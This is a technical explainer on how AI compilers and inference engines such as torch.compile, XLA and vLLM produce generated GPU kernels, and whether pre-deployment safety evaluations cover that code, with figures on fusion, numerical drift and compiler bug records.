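# Do pre-deployment evaluations cover the code a compiled AI model runs?

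## What code runs when a deployed model answers a prompt?

AI companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on large language models, which are programs that continue text. Training a model produces files of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Before a company releases a new model, it usually runs a pre-deployment safety evaluation, sometimes with the help of a government institute or another outside group. Testers send the model many prompts and tasks, and record how often it complies with harmful requests and how well it does at dangerous work such as breaking into computers. The developer then publishes the results in a report that normally identifies the model by a name and version, which stand for a set of weights.

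Weights cannot answer a prompt until software turns them into instructions for a processor, which it can do in many ways. A build is the weights together with the compiler output, software versions, settings and hardware that run them. A served build is one that answers real users, and one model may have several at once. Two builds of the same weights can run quite different code, for reasons that are easiest to see by following one prompt down to the chip.

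### From weights to kernels

When a user types a question, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through a long series of operators, which are single mathematical steps such as a matrix multiplication or an addition. A typical stretch of three operators multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and sets every negative result to zero, written relu(xW + b). A large model runs many such stretches and then outputs a score for every token that could come next.

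The model's arithmetic runs on a GPU, a chip with many cores that work in parallel, or on another accelerator such as Google's TPU. A kernel is a program that carries out one or more operators on such a chip. Library kernels are kernels for common operators that chip makers and other specialists have already written, tested and shipped in libraries.

The simplest way to run a model is eager mode, in which software goes through the model one operator at a time and calls an existing kernel for each. PyTorch, the framework in which many developers write their models, does this by default. Researchers like eager mode because they can stop the program anywhere and look at the numbers. But *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the framework cannot optimise across operators because it handles only one at a time. In the example above, eager mode launches a separate kernel for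 each step, and the intermediate results travel to the GPU's main memory and back between steps. A compiler that has the whole sequence can merge steps into one kernel, which is called operator fusion.

Ansel and colleagues ran more than 180 models on an NVIDIA A100 GPU and found that compiling them made them 2.27 times as fast as eager mode on average. That speedup gives anyone who pays for thousands of GPUs a good reason to serve compiled code.

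### The stages of compilation

The compiler in that test was torch.compile, which comes with PyTorch. It has a front end, TorchDynamo, and a default back end, TorchInductor. PyTorch's documentation, *torch.compiler* (2023), also lists other back ends, including NVIDIA's TensorRT and Apache TVM, so knowing that a model was compiled is not enough to know which code runs.

A PyTorch model is ordinary Python code. Just before a Python function runs, TorchDynamo steps through its instructions and collects the mathematical ones into a graph, which records the operators and the data that flows between them. When an instruction does not fit into a graph, such as a call to an outside library, TorchDynamo closes the graph, lets Python execute the instruction, and starts a new graph after it. Ansel and colleagues tested 46 models from the Hugging Face library, and TorchDynamo captured 41 of them in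 a single graph each.

The graph contains no branches. Ansel and colleagues give the example of a function that joins two arrays, then doubles the result if it has more than two elements and otherwise adds 2 to it. The compiled version contains only the doubling or only the addition, depending on the size of the first input. To keep this safe, TorchDynamo attaches checks, called guards, that run before each reuse of the compiled code. If the guards fail, TorchDynamo compiles a new version. The code that exists therefore depends on the inputs that have arrived so far, even at this early stage.

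**Rewriting.** The compiler next replaces many operators with simpler ones. The base-2 logarithm, for instance, becomes a natural logarithm and a multiplication:

log₂(x) = ln(x) × (1 / ln 2) ≈ ln(x) × 1.4427

On paper the two sides are equal. On a computer, which rounds after each step, they may differ in the last digit.

In the **lowering** step, TorchInductor translates each remaining operator into a description of what to do with single elements of an array. For the logarithm, the steps are to load an element, take its natural logarithm, multiply by 1.4427, and return the result. TorchInductor then chooses which steps to combine into one kernel, what order to run the kernels in, and where to store results in memory. It can also insert a call to a library kernel instead of generating new code, and it uses PyTorch's original implementation of any operator it has no translation for.

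**Generating source code.** For GPUs, TorchInductor writes its kernels in Triton, OpenAI's language for GPU programs. The logarithm kernel is about ten lines long. It takes a block of elements, does the two calculations on all of them, writes the results back, and masks any positions past the end of the array. For matrix multiplication, which is harder, TorchInductor fills in templates that combine handwritten and generated code.

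Compilers can also choose among many implementations of the same operation. In the university lecture *Deep Learning Compilers*, Khatchadourian (2026) says there are tens of thousands of valid ways to implement one multiplication of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices on one GPU, differing in block size, loop order, memory layout and other details. Compilers search these implementations for a fast one, a process called autotuning, and the fastest on one type of GPU may not be the fastest on another.

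**Producing machine code.** Another set of compilers turns the source into instructions that the chip can execute. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) names the Triton compiler for GPUs and GCC or Clang for CPUs. The result is a generated kernel, which a compiler has written for one model, data type, shape or device. This matters to a developer looking for a fault because, as Khatchadourian puts it, "the kernel that ran is not the code you wrote".

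Google's equivalent is XLA, which it first designed for TPUs and later extended to GPUs and CPUs. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, every way of serving a model on a TPU ends in XLA, including from PyTorch. The stages are much the same. OpenXLA's *XLA architecture* describes passes that apply to any hardware, then passes for the particular chip, then code generation. For each instruction, XLA either uses a library or generates its own code, according to OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*. OpenXLA also explains that when TensorFlow (Google's framework) runs a model eagerly, without XLA, it uses a precompiled kernel for each operation, whereas XLA generates kernels unique to the model.

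### What the inference engine adds

A company that serves a model to the public uses an inference engine, which is software that loads the model, groups requests into batches and runs the kernels. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines.

The engine collects requests from many users into a batch and sends them through the kernels together, because a GPU that works on one request leaves most of its capacity idle. The batch size rises and falls with traffic. The engine also caches the intermediate results from earlier tokens, which are used to produce each new one, so that the GPU does not have to compute them again. With this cache, the first pass handles all the prompt's tokens together and each later pass typically handles one new token per request, so the kernels receive arrays of very different shapes in the two phases. At the end of each pass, the engine turns the model's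 scores into probabilities and picks a token, a step called sampling. When the "temperature" setting is zero, it always picks the token with the highest probability. The engine adds the new token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

An engine may bring its own compiler as well. vLLM compiles models by default, as Govedič, Zou and colleagues, in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, explain. The documentation of vLLM sets out four steps:

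1. TorchDynamo captures the whole model as one graph that leaves the batch size open.
2. vLLM may split or specialise this graph, and TorchInductor compiles the pieces, with extra rewriting steps that vLLM supplies.
3. vLLM saves the compiled files in a cache for later use.
4. CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, records the sequence of kernel launches and replays it, which saves time on the CPU.

According to the same page, this "is NOT torch.compile" but a custom compiler that vLLM's developers built from PyTorch's internal parts. Unlike torch.compile, it drops the guards described above so that a single compiled version can serve every batch size. This assumes that none of the guards restricts the graph to particular input shapes. A tester who loads the same weights and applies plain torch.compile may therefore run different code than a vLLM server does.

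An operator of vLLM can also ask for separate versions for particular batch sizes, such as 1, 2 and 4. Govedič and colleagues note that torch.compile may then do more autotuning to select the best kernels for those sizes. For matrix multiplication, it can choose between Triton and NVIDIA's cuBLAS and CUTLASS libraries. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents a version of vLLM for Amazon's own AI chips that produces a separate binary for every combination of sequence length and batch size. One set of weights on one machine then has many binaries, and the length of the prompt and the number of other requests affect which one runs.

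Settings further increase the number of possible builds. In vLLM, one command-line option turns off compilation and returns the model to eager mode. Others turn off only vLLM's changes to torch.compile, only TorchInductor, or only the replay of kernel launches. Engineers use these options to find faults. But if an evaluation team starts the engine with different options from the production team, it tests a different build, and the model's name would not show the difference.

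### Why the order of a sum matters

These details matter because correct kernels can give different numbers. The differences arise because computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this limit with a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format can only hold 1,250, so the remaining 3.4 is lost.

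It follows that the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary Python,

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to the huge number. In the second line the huge numbers cancel before the 0.1 arrives. Thinking Machines also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them up in 10,000 random orders. The program printed 102 different results, all of them tiny.

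A language model is full of long sums. Each entry of a matrix product is one:

c_ij = a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + … + a_iK·b_Kj

where K is often in the thousands. How a kernel orders these additions depends on how it divides the work. If the batch is large, each core of the GPU can take whole sums for itself. If the batch is small, many cores would have nothing to do, so a fast kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores, and combine the partial sums at the end. TorchInductor makes a similar choice when it generates code: it loads a short sum into a single block, and works through a long one in a loop.

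The effect occurs even when the kernel is deterministic. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. But when it multiplied a row alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, the results differed by as much as 1,669.25. The gap was this large because the test used values from −1,000 to 1,000, so individual products reached a million and then largely cancelled. An ordinary layer of a model should show a far smaller gap, but the mechanism is the same. Traffic sets the batch size, and the batch size can change the order of additions, so a user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines identifies this as the main reason commercial services give varying answers even at temperature zero.

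Numerical drift is the small difference in output between kernels that are all correct within rounding. It usually doesn't change which token the model chooses. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, drift can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

### What it means to cover a kernel

Drift is harmless to a correct kernel's reputation, but a generated kernel can also be plainly wrong, since compilers have bugs. A claim that a safety evaluation "covered" the code of a served build may therefore mean three different things:

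- **The evaluation executed the kernel.** The program that answers users also ran at some point while testers were sending their prompts.
- **Someone checked the kernel's output against a reference.** The usual reference is the same model in eager mode. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GraphNet*, for example, run a model in eager mode, record the output, run the compiled version, and count the result as correct if the two agree within a set tolerance.
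- **Testers measured the model's safety behaviour while that kernel ran.** They have a refusal rate, or some other safety result, that belongs to a build containing this kernel.

None of these guarantees the others. A compiler developer can check a kernel on random numbers without running any safety test. An evaluation of coding skill can execute a kernel thousands of times and give no information about refusals. A team can also measure refusals on a build with a faulty kernel, without ever comparing the kernel's output to a reference, and publish a refusal rate that is accurate for that build but misleading as a measure of the model's weights.

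## How does operator fusion produce code that no library contains?

Operator fusion merges adjacent operators into one kernel to save trips to main memory, which take up most of the running time of a simple operator such as an addition. The merged kernel depends on which operators are adjacent in the model, so it is often one that nobody has written before.

### One kernel in place of three

Suppose a model adds two arrays x and r, applies the function SiLU to the sum, and multiplies the result by a third array g. SiLU turns a number v into v / (1 + e^(−v)), which is close to zero for large negative numbers and close to v for large positive ones. Many language models contain a step like this. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) gives a common form, SiLU(AW₁) ⊙ (AW₂), where the matrix products AW₁ and AW₂ replace x + r and g, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication.

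Let each array have 2,048 × 4,096 elements in bf16, a floating-point format that takes 16 bits, or two bytes, per number. One array then occupies 16 MiB. Eager mode runs three kernels one after another:

```
add:        for each i:  a[i] = bf16(x[i] + r[i])
silu:       for each i:  s[i] = bf16(a[i] / (1 + exp(-a[i])))
multiply:   for each i:  y[i] = bf16(s[i] * g[i])
```

The fused version needs one:

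```
add_silu_multiply:
    for each i:
        t = x[i] + r[i]
        t = t / (1 + exp(-t))
        y[i] = bf16(t * g[i])
```

The GPU's cores process the elements in parallel, but each element goes through the steps in this order. A single number, t, which never leaves the core, replaces the intermediate arrays a and s.

| Kernel | Reads | Writes | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | x, r | a | 48 MiB |
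| silu | a | s | 32 MiB |
| multiply | s, g | y | 48 MiB |
| **all three** | 5 arrays | 3 arrays | **128 MiB** |
| **fused** | x, r, g | y | **64 MiB** |

Both versions do the same arithmetic, but the fused one moves half as much data. On a GPU whose memory transfers 2 terabytes per second, moving the data alone would take about 67 microseconds without fusion and 34 with it.

Fusion saves more on longer chains. If each operator has a single input, a chain of n operators moves 2n arrays without fusion and 2 with it. Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026), in *Deep Learning Compilers: Architecture, Optimization, and Empirical Characterization*, timed a chain of elementwise operators on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. Compiled with torch.compile, the chain ran 8.21 times as fast as in eager mode, and its peak extra memory fell from 192 MB to 32 MB. A normalisation layer followed by elementwise steps ran 4.43 times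 as fast.

A library can contain separate kernels for addition, SiLU and multiplication. It may also contain a kernel that combines the last two, since that pair is common. But it will contain a kernel for all three steps in this order only if someone anticipated the need for it. The compiler writes the kernel after it finds the three steps in the model's graph, so nobody has to anticipate the combination.

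### Why the fused result can differ without being wrong

In the pseudocode, the separate kernels also round to bf16 three times, while the fused kernel rounds only once, at the end. This can change the answer.

A bf16 number has eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring bf16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078) apart. An example calculation is (x + r) − 1 with x = 1 and r = 2⁻⁸ (about 0.0039).

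- **Separate kernels.** The sum 1 + 2⁻⁸ lies exactly halfway between two bf16 numbers, 1 and 1 + 2⁻⁷. The usual rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, which is 1. The second kernel then computes 1 − 1 = 0.
- **Fused kernel.** It keeps the sum in 32 bits, which is enough to hold 1 + 2⁻⁸ exactly. The subtraction leaves 2⁻⁸, and the kernel returns 0.0039.

Here the fused kernel gives the right answer and eager mode loses r. But testers who compare compiled code with eager mode would record the fused kernel's answer as a deviation.

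Fusion affects the rounding between operators more than the arithmetic inside a matrix multiplication. According to PyTorch, kernels for 16-bit matrix multiplication typically add up their products in 32 bits even without fusion.

*Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, by the developers of one fusion compiler, lists several other reasons why fused code rarely matches eager mode bit for bit. A fused kernel has to keep the intermediate values of several operators in the chip's small, fast memory at once, so it may have to work on smaller tiles (the blocks of elements that a kernel handles at a time). Tile size affects the order in which the kernel adds up a long sum. Chips also approximate functions such as the reciprocal square root in several rounds, and two kernels may use different numbers of rounds. Only operators that move data without calculating anything, such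 as a transpose, can in theory match exactly, and fusing those seldom helps much.

PyTorch has a setting, emulate_precision_casts, that makes compiled code round more like eager mode. PyTorch's developers sometimes need it for their own tests. In *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100*, they turned it on because a compiled image model had failed an accuracy check in training on an AMD GPU. The model failed with fp16, another 16-bit format, but passed with bf16 and 32-bit numbers.

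Fused code can be less accurate than eager mode. The developers of the fusion compiler argue that fused code accumulates no more error, because it rounds only at the edges of a fused group. This is plausible for a simple chain of operations, but a PyTorch developer gives a counterexample in the forum post *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*. The function calculates m = x·c and then returns e^(m − x·c). The exponent should be zero and the answer 1, but the compiled function returned infinity.

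The cause was the fused multiply-add (FMA) instruction, which multiplies and adds but rounds only once, at the end. The compiled code rounded m but subtracted an unrounded x·c from it. The exponent was then the rounding error of m, which is tiny for ordinary values but not for huge ones. Just above 2³¹, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 256 apart, so rounding can be off by up to 128, and e¹²⁸ is too large for the format.

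Such subtractions are common. Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. The same post describes a compiled softmax that calculated the largest score in one kernel and repeated part of the calculation, with different rounding, in the next. The post's author wanted to turn FMA off for most kernels. A reply objected that the fault lay in expecting two separately calculated products to cancel, not in FMA.

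Either way, each step was correct within rounding but the result was useless, so the example is hard to classify as either numerical drift or a correctness bug. Most differences due to fusion are drift, though compilers also make mistakes when they fuse operators. Even small drift can occasionally change a model's response from refusal to compliance.

### Why nobody can test every fused kernel in advance

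Library developers know which kernels they will ship and can test each one, but the number of possible fused kernels grows too quickly to test them all.

Take a chain of 10 operators, any of which the compiler can fuse with its neighbours. A fused kernel covers an unbroken run of two or more of them. The first and last operator determine the run, so there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possibilities. Suppose the model may run in 2 data types, on inputs of 4 classes of shape, with 8 tile sizes to choose from. Then the number of possible kernels is

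45 × 2 × 4 × 8 = 2,880.

A single build contains only a few of these, depending on where the compiler cuts the chain. A chain of ten operators has nine gaps, and the compiler can cut or not cut at each, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to divide it. Each cut also rounds the intermediate result, which has to go to main memory in 16 bits. In the example above, the result is 0 with a cut before the subtraction and 0.0039 with no cut. Two compiler versions with different fusion rules can therefore produce code that gives different results, even if neither version has a bug.

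These rules also take the hardware into account. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta adapted TorchInductor to its own AI chip. Meta's version estimates how much fast memory each kernel will need and adjusts both the fusion and the tile sizes to fit. The compiler may well group the same model's operations differently for an NVIDIA GPU, which has different amounts of memory in different places.

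The ten operators above were known in advance, but a library's developers would have to prepare for chains they have not seen. According to Zhu and colleagues, PyTorch's core library has almost 200 operators and the full one more than 540. In a recommendation model they compiled, a generated kernel combined 3.9 operators on average and 12 at most. Even if only 50 operators were simple enough to fuse freely, they would form 50⁴ = 6.25 million sequences of four. Most would never occur in a real model, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones will.

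PyTorch's developers ran into a version of this problem. Eager mode has some prewritten operators that process a whole list of arrays at once. Lazos explains in *Explicit horizontal fusion with foreach_map and torch.compile* that it is difficult to support every combination of arguments, such as single numbers mixed with lists. The prototype he presents relies on the compiler to handle these combinations. Li and colleagues, who built the GraphNet dataset of models, add that vendors struggle to keep their libraries up to date with new low-precision number formats. The language and vision models in their dataset often have around 512 operators, and the largest graph has 3,686.

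Many examples of the resulting code are readily available. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a dataset for training AI systems to write GPU code, includes about 18,000 PyTorch programs together with Triton code from TorchInductor. These come from an existing collection, GPUMODE-KernelBook.

A developer can still test the kernels of one finished build, since they are limited in number and the compiler can save them as source code. But the testing has to happen after compilation, and the results don't automatically carry over to the next build.

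### What else decides which code runs

The code can still change after the compiler groups the operators. The first reason is autotuning, which times many versions of a kernel on the actual GPU.

In *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) tuned one attention kernel for a single model, batch size and sequence length. (Attention is the operator a language model uses to relate each token to earlier ones.) The autotuner tried 450 versions, while a leading handwritten library offered 30 that applied. The autotuner's versions also varied more, with the most diverse one using 475 different kinds of instruction, compared with at most 224 in the library's code. They put the number of versions at up to 1,000 for each input shape.

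When Ringlein and colleagues took the best versions for an AMD MI250 and ran them on an NVIDIA A100, some ran at as little as 7% of the speed of the A100's own best version. Some versions were valid on only one of the two GPUs. So a company that evaluates a model on one type of GPU and serves it on another should expect to run different code on each.

Triton's built-in autotuner also discards its results when the process ends, so the next process has to tune again. When two versions of a kernel are almost equally fast, small variations in timing could lead two servers to choose different ones. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. When Ringlein and colleagues looked, 7 of vLLM's 57 Triton kernels used autotuning, and none of SGLang's 13 did. People had written those kernels, however, and TorchInductor does its own tuning for the code it generates.

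A setting controls how much of this tuning torch.compile does. In "max-autotune" mode, it also times alternative kernels for matrix multiplication. In *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, Waseem and Hassan (2026) tested this mode on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For one of them, on an NVIDIA A10G GPU, switching from another compilation mode to max-autotune saved 42.7 milliseconds per inference. A production team will want that saving, but an evaluation team may have no reason to wait for the extra tuning.

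Compilation does not always make a model faster. Waseem and Hassan found that it sped up a robot model called GR00T on an H100, a data-centre GPU, but slowed it down on NVIDIA's smaller Jetson Thor, where the compiler had added kernels that copy and convert data. For another model on the H100, one 8-bit number format was the slowest of three without compilation and the fastest with it. Waseem and Hassan treat compilation as neutral for accuracy apart from rounding, but they warn that switching to fewer bits requires new accuracy tests. Compiling a model may therefore give an engineer a good reason to switch to fewer bits as well, which is the riskier change.

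#### Shapes and live traffic

The compiler can also tailor code to the shape of the input. When torch.compile first compiles a function, it assumes that later inputs will have the same shape. PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes* (2023) illustrates this with a function that multiplies an array by its own length, called on arrays of 10, 20, 30 and 40 numbers. The compiler produces four graphs if shapes are fixed and one if the length is left open. By default, it compiles for length 10, then recompiles when the array of 20 arrives and leaves the length open from then on. An array with only one element may still get its own version, so a single request can run different code than a batch.

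Under these rules, the compiler generates the kernel for a new shape when the first input of that shape arrives. In a live service, that input comes from a user, and no evaluation can have run the kernel before then.

Wen and colleagues measured how this affects compile time and kernel speed, using four shapes that the compiler had not seen. With fixed shapes, it compiled four times, taking 2.5 seconds in total. With open shapes, it took 0.76 seconds for the first shape and almost no time for the others, but the shared kernel ran 3.2 to 10.8 per cent slower than the specialised ones. Engineers who know which shapes are common therefore have a reason to specialise for them.

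vLLM is designed to prevent compilation under live traffic. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of how long vLLM takes to start, describes torch.compile as the fourth step of its start-up, and Govedič and colleagues give "no recompilations during model serving" as one of the project's aims. In such a service the generated kernels should exist before the first prompt comes in. An evaluator could in principle list them all, which is not possible if the server keeps compiling.

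Traffic still determines which of the existing kernels run. vLLM replays recorded sequences of kernel launches, and a recording made for one batch size works only for that size. Recordings also take up memory, so a server can keep them only for some batch sizes. Waseem and Hassan kept four recordings at a batch size of eight, which reserved 11 to 13 GB on top of 13 to 14 GB of weights. *TaxBreak* (2026) notes that compiled models may also fall back to eager mode when the workload changes too much, so a mostly compiled service can still run some uncompiled code.

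Libraries also select code by array shape and batch size, and would do so even if nobody compiled anything. The handwritten attention libraries that Ringlein and colleagues describe have 50,000 to 70,000 lines of code and select fragments according to data type, batch size and array shape. Waseem and Hassan occasionally saw a model slow down after they removed part of its input, probably because the library switched to another kernel for the smaller array.

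#### The last translation

For an NVIDIA GPU, Triton first compiles a generated kernel to PTX, an assembly language that works across several generations of chips. NVIDIA's assembler, or the device driver if the program arrives as PTX, then translates the PTX into machine code for the specific chip. A new version of either can change the instructions the GPU executes, even when the weights, the PyTorch version and the generated source code stay the same. For Meta's chip, the ordinary C++ compiler Clang produces the machine code.

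A build record that stops at the Triton source is therefore incomplete. It would also have to include the assembler or driver version.

### What stays in libraries

A compiled model usually still runs its heaviest computations in kernels that people have written and tuned over years, so it would be wrong to conclude that it runs mostly on new and untested code.

This is especially true of matrix multiplication, as the results of Wen and colleagues indirectly show. Compilation changed the running time of a block of two matrix multiplications and of an attention block by no more than 1%, because library kernels accounted for nearly all of that time. A block of convolutions, the main operator of many image models, sped up by 12%. PyTorch normally sends convolutions to a library too, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN.

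Vendors' kernels are hard to beat. *tritonBLAS* (2025) presents a method for choosing settings for matrix multiplication in Triton. On an AMD MI300X GPU, with matrix sizes from the language model Llama 3, its kernels were on average 13.9% slower than those in AMD's libraries, which PyTorch calls by default.

The compiler often does not generate the attention code either. In the design that vLLM documents, the whole attention step is one custom operator, and TorchDynamo does not trace the code inside it. Waseem and Hassan's Llama-based robot models used FlashAttention-2, a well-known handwritten fused kernel. So fusion alone does not make a kernel new. A popular fused kernel in a library may have been tested more than an obscure library kernel for a single operator.

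Code that was once handwritten can later be generated, however. Govedič and colleagues give an example from vLLM. Some models follow SiLU with quantisation, which converts numbers to a format with fewer bits. vLLM's developers wrote a rule that fuses the two steps into one handwritten kernel, which increased throughput by up to 8%. Later they wrote the quantisation in ordinary PyTorch operators instead. TorchInductor could then fuse it with SiLU automatically, and the generated version was faster than the handwritten quantisation kernel. Upgrading the inference engine can thus replace a handwritten kernel with a generated one while the model's name stays the same.

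When TorchInductor uses a Triton kernel for matrix multiplication instead of a vendor's, it can also merge the operators just before or after the multiplication into the same kernel. How much time this saves depends on the size of the model. The two fused kernels in *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* combine the matrix products of the SiLU step with the elementwise work that follows. The faster of the two was 2.47 times as fast as eager mode for the smallest matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. For the largest matrices of a 72-billion-parameter model, both were slightly slower than eager mode. At that size, the multiplication takes almost all the time, so fusion can save little.

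In the most extreme case, MPK/Mirage, a compiler that vLLM's developers are exploring as an experiment, fuses a whole pass through a model into a single kernel. A tester could then no longer treat the matrix multiplications as separate library code.

### How many of the kernels are generated?

No one appears to have published a count of the generated and library kernels in a compiled language model. This is a serious gap, because the count would show how much of the code used to answer users had no tests before the compiler generated it.

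Some papers count kernels without separating them by origin. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) examined models that consist of a stack of nearly identical blocks. Each block launched 8 to 12 kernels per new token. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, this comes to

28 × 10 + 3 ≈ 283

launches per token, where the 3 stands for steps outside the blocks. The same sum gives about 323 for Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 blocks. Models in which each token passes through only a few of many "experts", or sub-networks, launch more kernels and a greater variety of them, according to *TaxBreak*.

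A block of this kind multiplies by seven weight matrices, and the software in that test merged two of these multiplications into one. The resulting six multiplications and the attention step would normally use library or handwritten kernels, and they account for seven of the block's ten or so launches. As a rough guess, that leaves three launches per block for compiler-generated kernels, or about 84 per token in Qwen-2.5-7B. Because the blocks are nearly identical, these 84 launches might come from only a handful of different kernels. Each kernel would run dozens of times per token, and a fault in one would affect every block.

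Compilation also reduces the total number of kernel launches. In the four robot models that Waseem and Hassan used for their comparison, which all contain a Llama-type language model, eager mode launched 1.9 to 2.8 times as many kernels as the compiled version. Fusion therefore eliminated about 47% to 64% of the launches. These figures don't measure how many of the remaining launches ran generated kernels.

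The closest published figure, from Zhu and colleagues, is for training a recommendation model on Meta's own chip. Generated kernels took 22% of the running time in the compiled parts. That figure excludes matrix multiplication and layer normalisation, for which Meta used handwritten kernels, so the share of total running time was lower. Across about 60 types of model in production, Triton kernels took 47% of the time not spent on matrix multiplication, but that includes kernels engineers wrote by hand.

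## Who tests generated kernels, and how often are they wrong?

Compiler developers test the compiler itself. They cannot test the kernels it will generate for someone else's model, because those kernels do not exist until the owner compiles the model. Companies that serve models can compare the compiled version with the uncompiled one, but they rarely publish the results. The public evidence on wrong kernels therefore comes mostly from users' bug reports and from researchers who test compilers on random programs.

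### How developers test a compiler

The basic test compiles a small function and checks its output. Li and colleagues, who studied silent faults in torch.compile, counted 475 of these tests in PyTorch's main test file for TorchInductor, and the full test collection is much larger. PyTorch's *Nested Graph Breaks* (2026) describes how developers tested a change to how TorchDynamo resumes after code that does not fit into a graph. They turned the change on in about 250 unit test files, then ran 82 complete models from a benchmark collection. All but one of the models passed, and the developers attributed the failure to the model already being unstable.

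This testing is likely to catch a change that breaks a common operator. But it can easily miss a fault that appears only with one particular combination of operator sequence, shape and data type, because a chain of just ten operators can produce thousands of different kernels.

Testers also need a correct answer to compare with. In differential testing, they get it from a second implementation of the same program, which for torch.compile is usually eager mode. Since correct kernels can round differently, the compiled output x only has to be close to the eager output y. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, gives the rule that PyTorch's allclose function applies to each element:

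|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol × |y|

Here atol is a fixed tolerance and rtol is a tolerance relative to the size of the reference. If a tester sets both to 0.01 and the reference is 2, the compiled kernel passes with any output from 1.97 to 2.03. If the reference is 0.001, it passes with any output from about −0.009 to 0.011, including zero and values with the wrong sign.

Small errors can also pass the test in each block and build up across the model. A kernel that makes each block's output 1% too large passes this test every time. Over the 28 blocks of Qwen-2.5-7B, the error would grow to 1.01²⁸ − 1, or about 32%, if nothing corrected it. Normalisation layers would remove a uniform error like this one, but not an error in only some of the elements. A tighter tolerance catches more faults but also rejects more correct kernels, including fused kernels that are more accurate than eager mode.

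Some faults barely change the output. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on checking whether two programs are equivalent, gives the example of a program that sums columns of numbers, applies the function GELU and adds a bias. GELU maps large negative numbers to almost zero. In 400,000 sampled outputs, the sum of half a column never rose above −3.7, which is low enough for GELU to return almost zero. A program that summed only half of every column would therefore give nearly the same result. The largest difference between the two programs was 0.0005, which many tolerances would allow. On other inputs, the sums might be larger and the results quite different.

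A further weakness is that eager mode can be wrong too. If both versions call the same faulty library kernel, they will agree.

### Testing compilers with random models

Fuzzing means testing a program on many random inputs and looking for failures. For an AI compiler, each input is a small model made of random operators. Most random combinations are invalid because operators have requirements, such as matrix multiplication needing matrices of matching sizes. NNSmith, a fuzzer from 2022, uses a constraint solver to find sizes that fit. NeuRI, from 2023, infers rules for combining operators, which lets it generate a wider range of models.

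Newer fuzzers target particular parts of the compiler. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) presents OATest, which generates models to test the compiler's optimisations. In two weeks, it found 56 previously unknown bugs in TVM and ONNX Runtime, another system for running models. Developers confirmed 42 of them, and 33 of those were in optimisations. Most of the 33 involved a single optimisation rather than a combination.

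A fuzzer can also waste much of its time on faults it has already found. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, used NeuRI to generate 10,000 programs for each of three compilers. ONNX Runtime produced 276 crash reports, 272 from one fault and four from another. TorchInductor produced 49 reports from three faults.

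Feng and colleagues then built a fuzzer, Reprise, that avoids triggering known faults. A person describes the combination of operators, shapes and values that triggers a fault. If the next random operator would complete this pattern, Reprise picks a different one. This reduced crash reports for TorchInductor from 594 to 37, though in only one run per configuration. Reprise found 25 new bugs across the three compilers, and developers have fixed or confirmed 19 of them.

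One of the patterns describes a wrong result in torch.compile, not a crash. The program computes v + eᵛ, where v is the output of the function ELU. When v is about −0.567, eᵛ is about 0.567, so the two terms cancel. The compiled program loses this cancellation and gives a different result from eager mode. TorchInductor would normally fuse the three operators (ELU, exponential and addition) into one kernel. The pattern requires at least 10,000 input elements, so a test with only a few numbers could easily miss the fault.

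Reprise's test programs are small. Their arrays have at most four dimensions, with at most 32 elements along each, and mostly hold 32-bit numbers between −1 and 1. A language model typically uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and its arrays are thousands of elements wide. TorchInductor generates different code for long sums than for short ones, so small tests may seldom run the code that a language model needs.

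### The record of torch.compile

Li and colleagues compiled the fullest public record of correctness bugs in torch.compile, meaning faults that give wrong output without a crash or warning. They searched PyTorch's issue tracker for closed issues from April 2023 to April 2025 that mention "torch.compile", and then filtered them by hand:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (all issues found) | | 2,542 |
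| Feature request or call for help | 581 | 1,961 |
| Not a bug in torch.compile | 379 | 1,582 |
| Some other kind of bug, such as a crash | 1,329 | 253 |
| Developers did not confirm it | 93 | 160 |
| Duplicate | 34 | 126 |
| No clear cause | 10 | 116 |

They sorted the 116 bugs by the part of the compiler at fault. They also tested whether five existing tools could find the 77 bugs that had a known fix and that they could reproduce on ordinary hardware:

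| Type | Bugs | Share | Among the 77 | Found by the five tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 44 | 37.9% | 33 | 17 |
| Memory | 39 | 33.6% | 22 | 6 |
| Graph | 23 | 19.8% | 15 | 0 |
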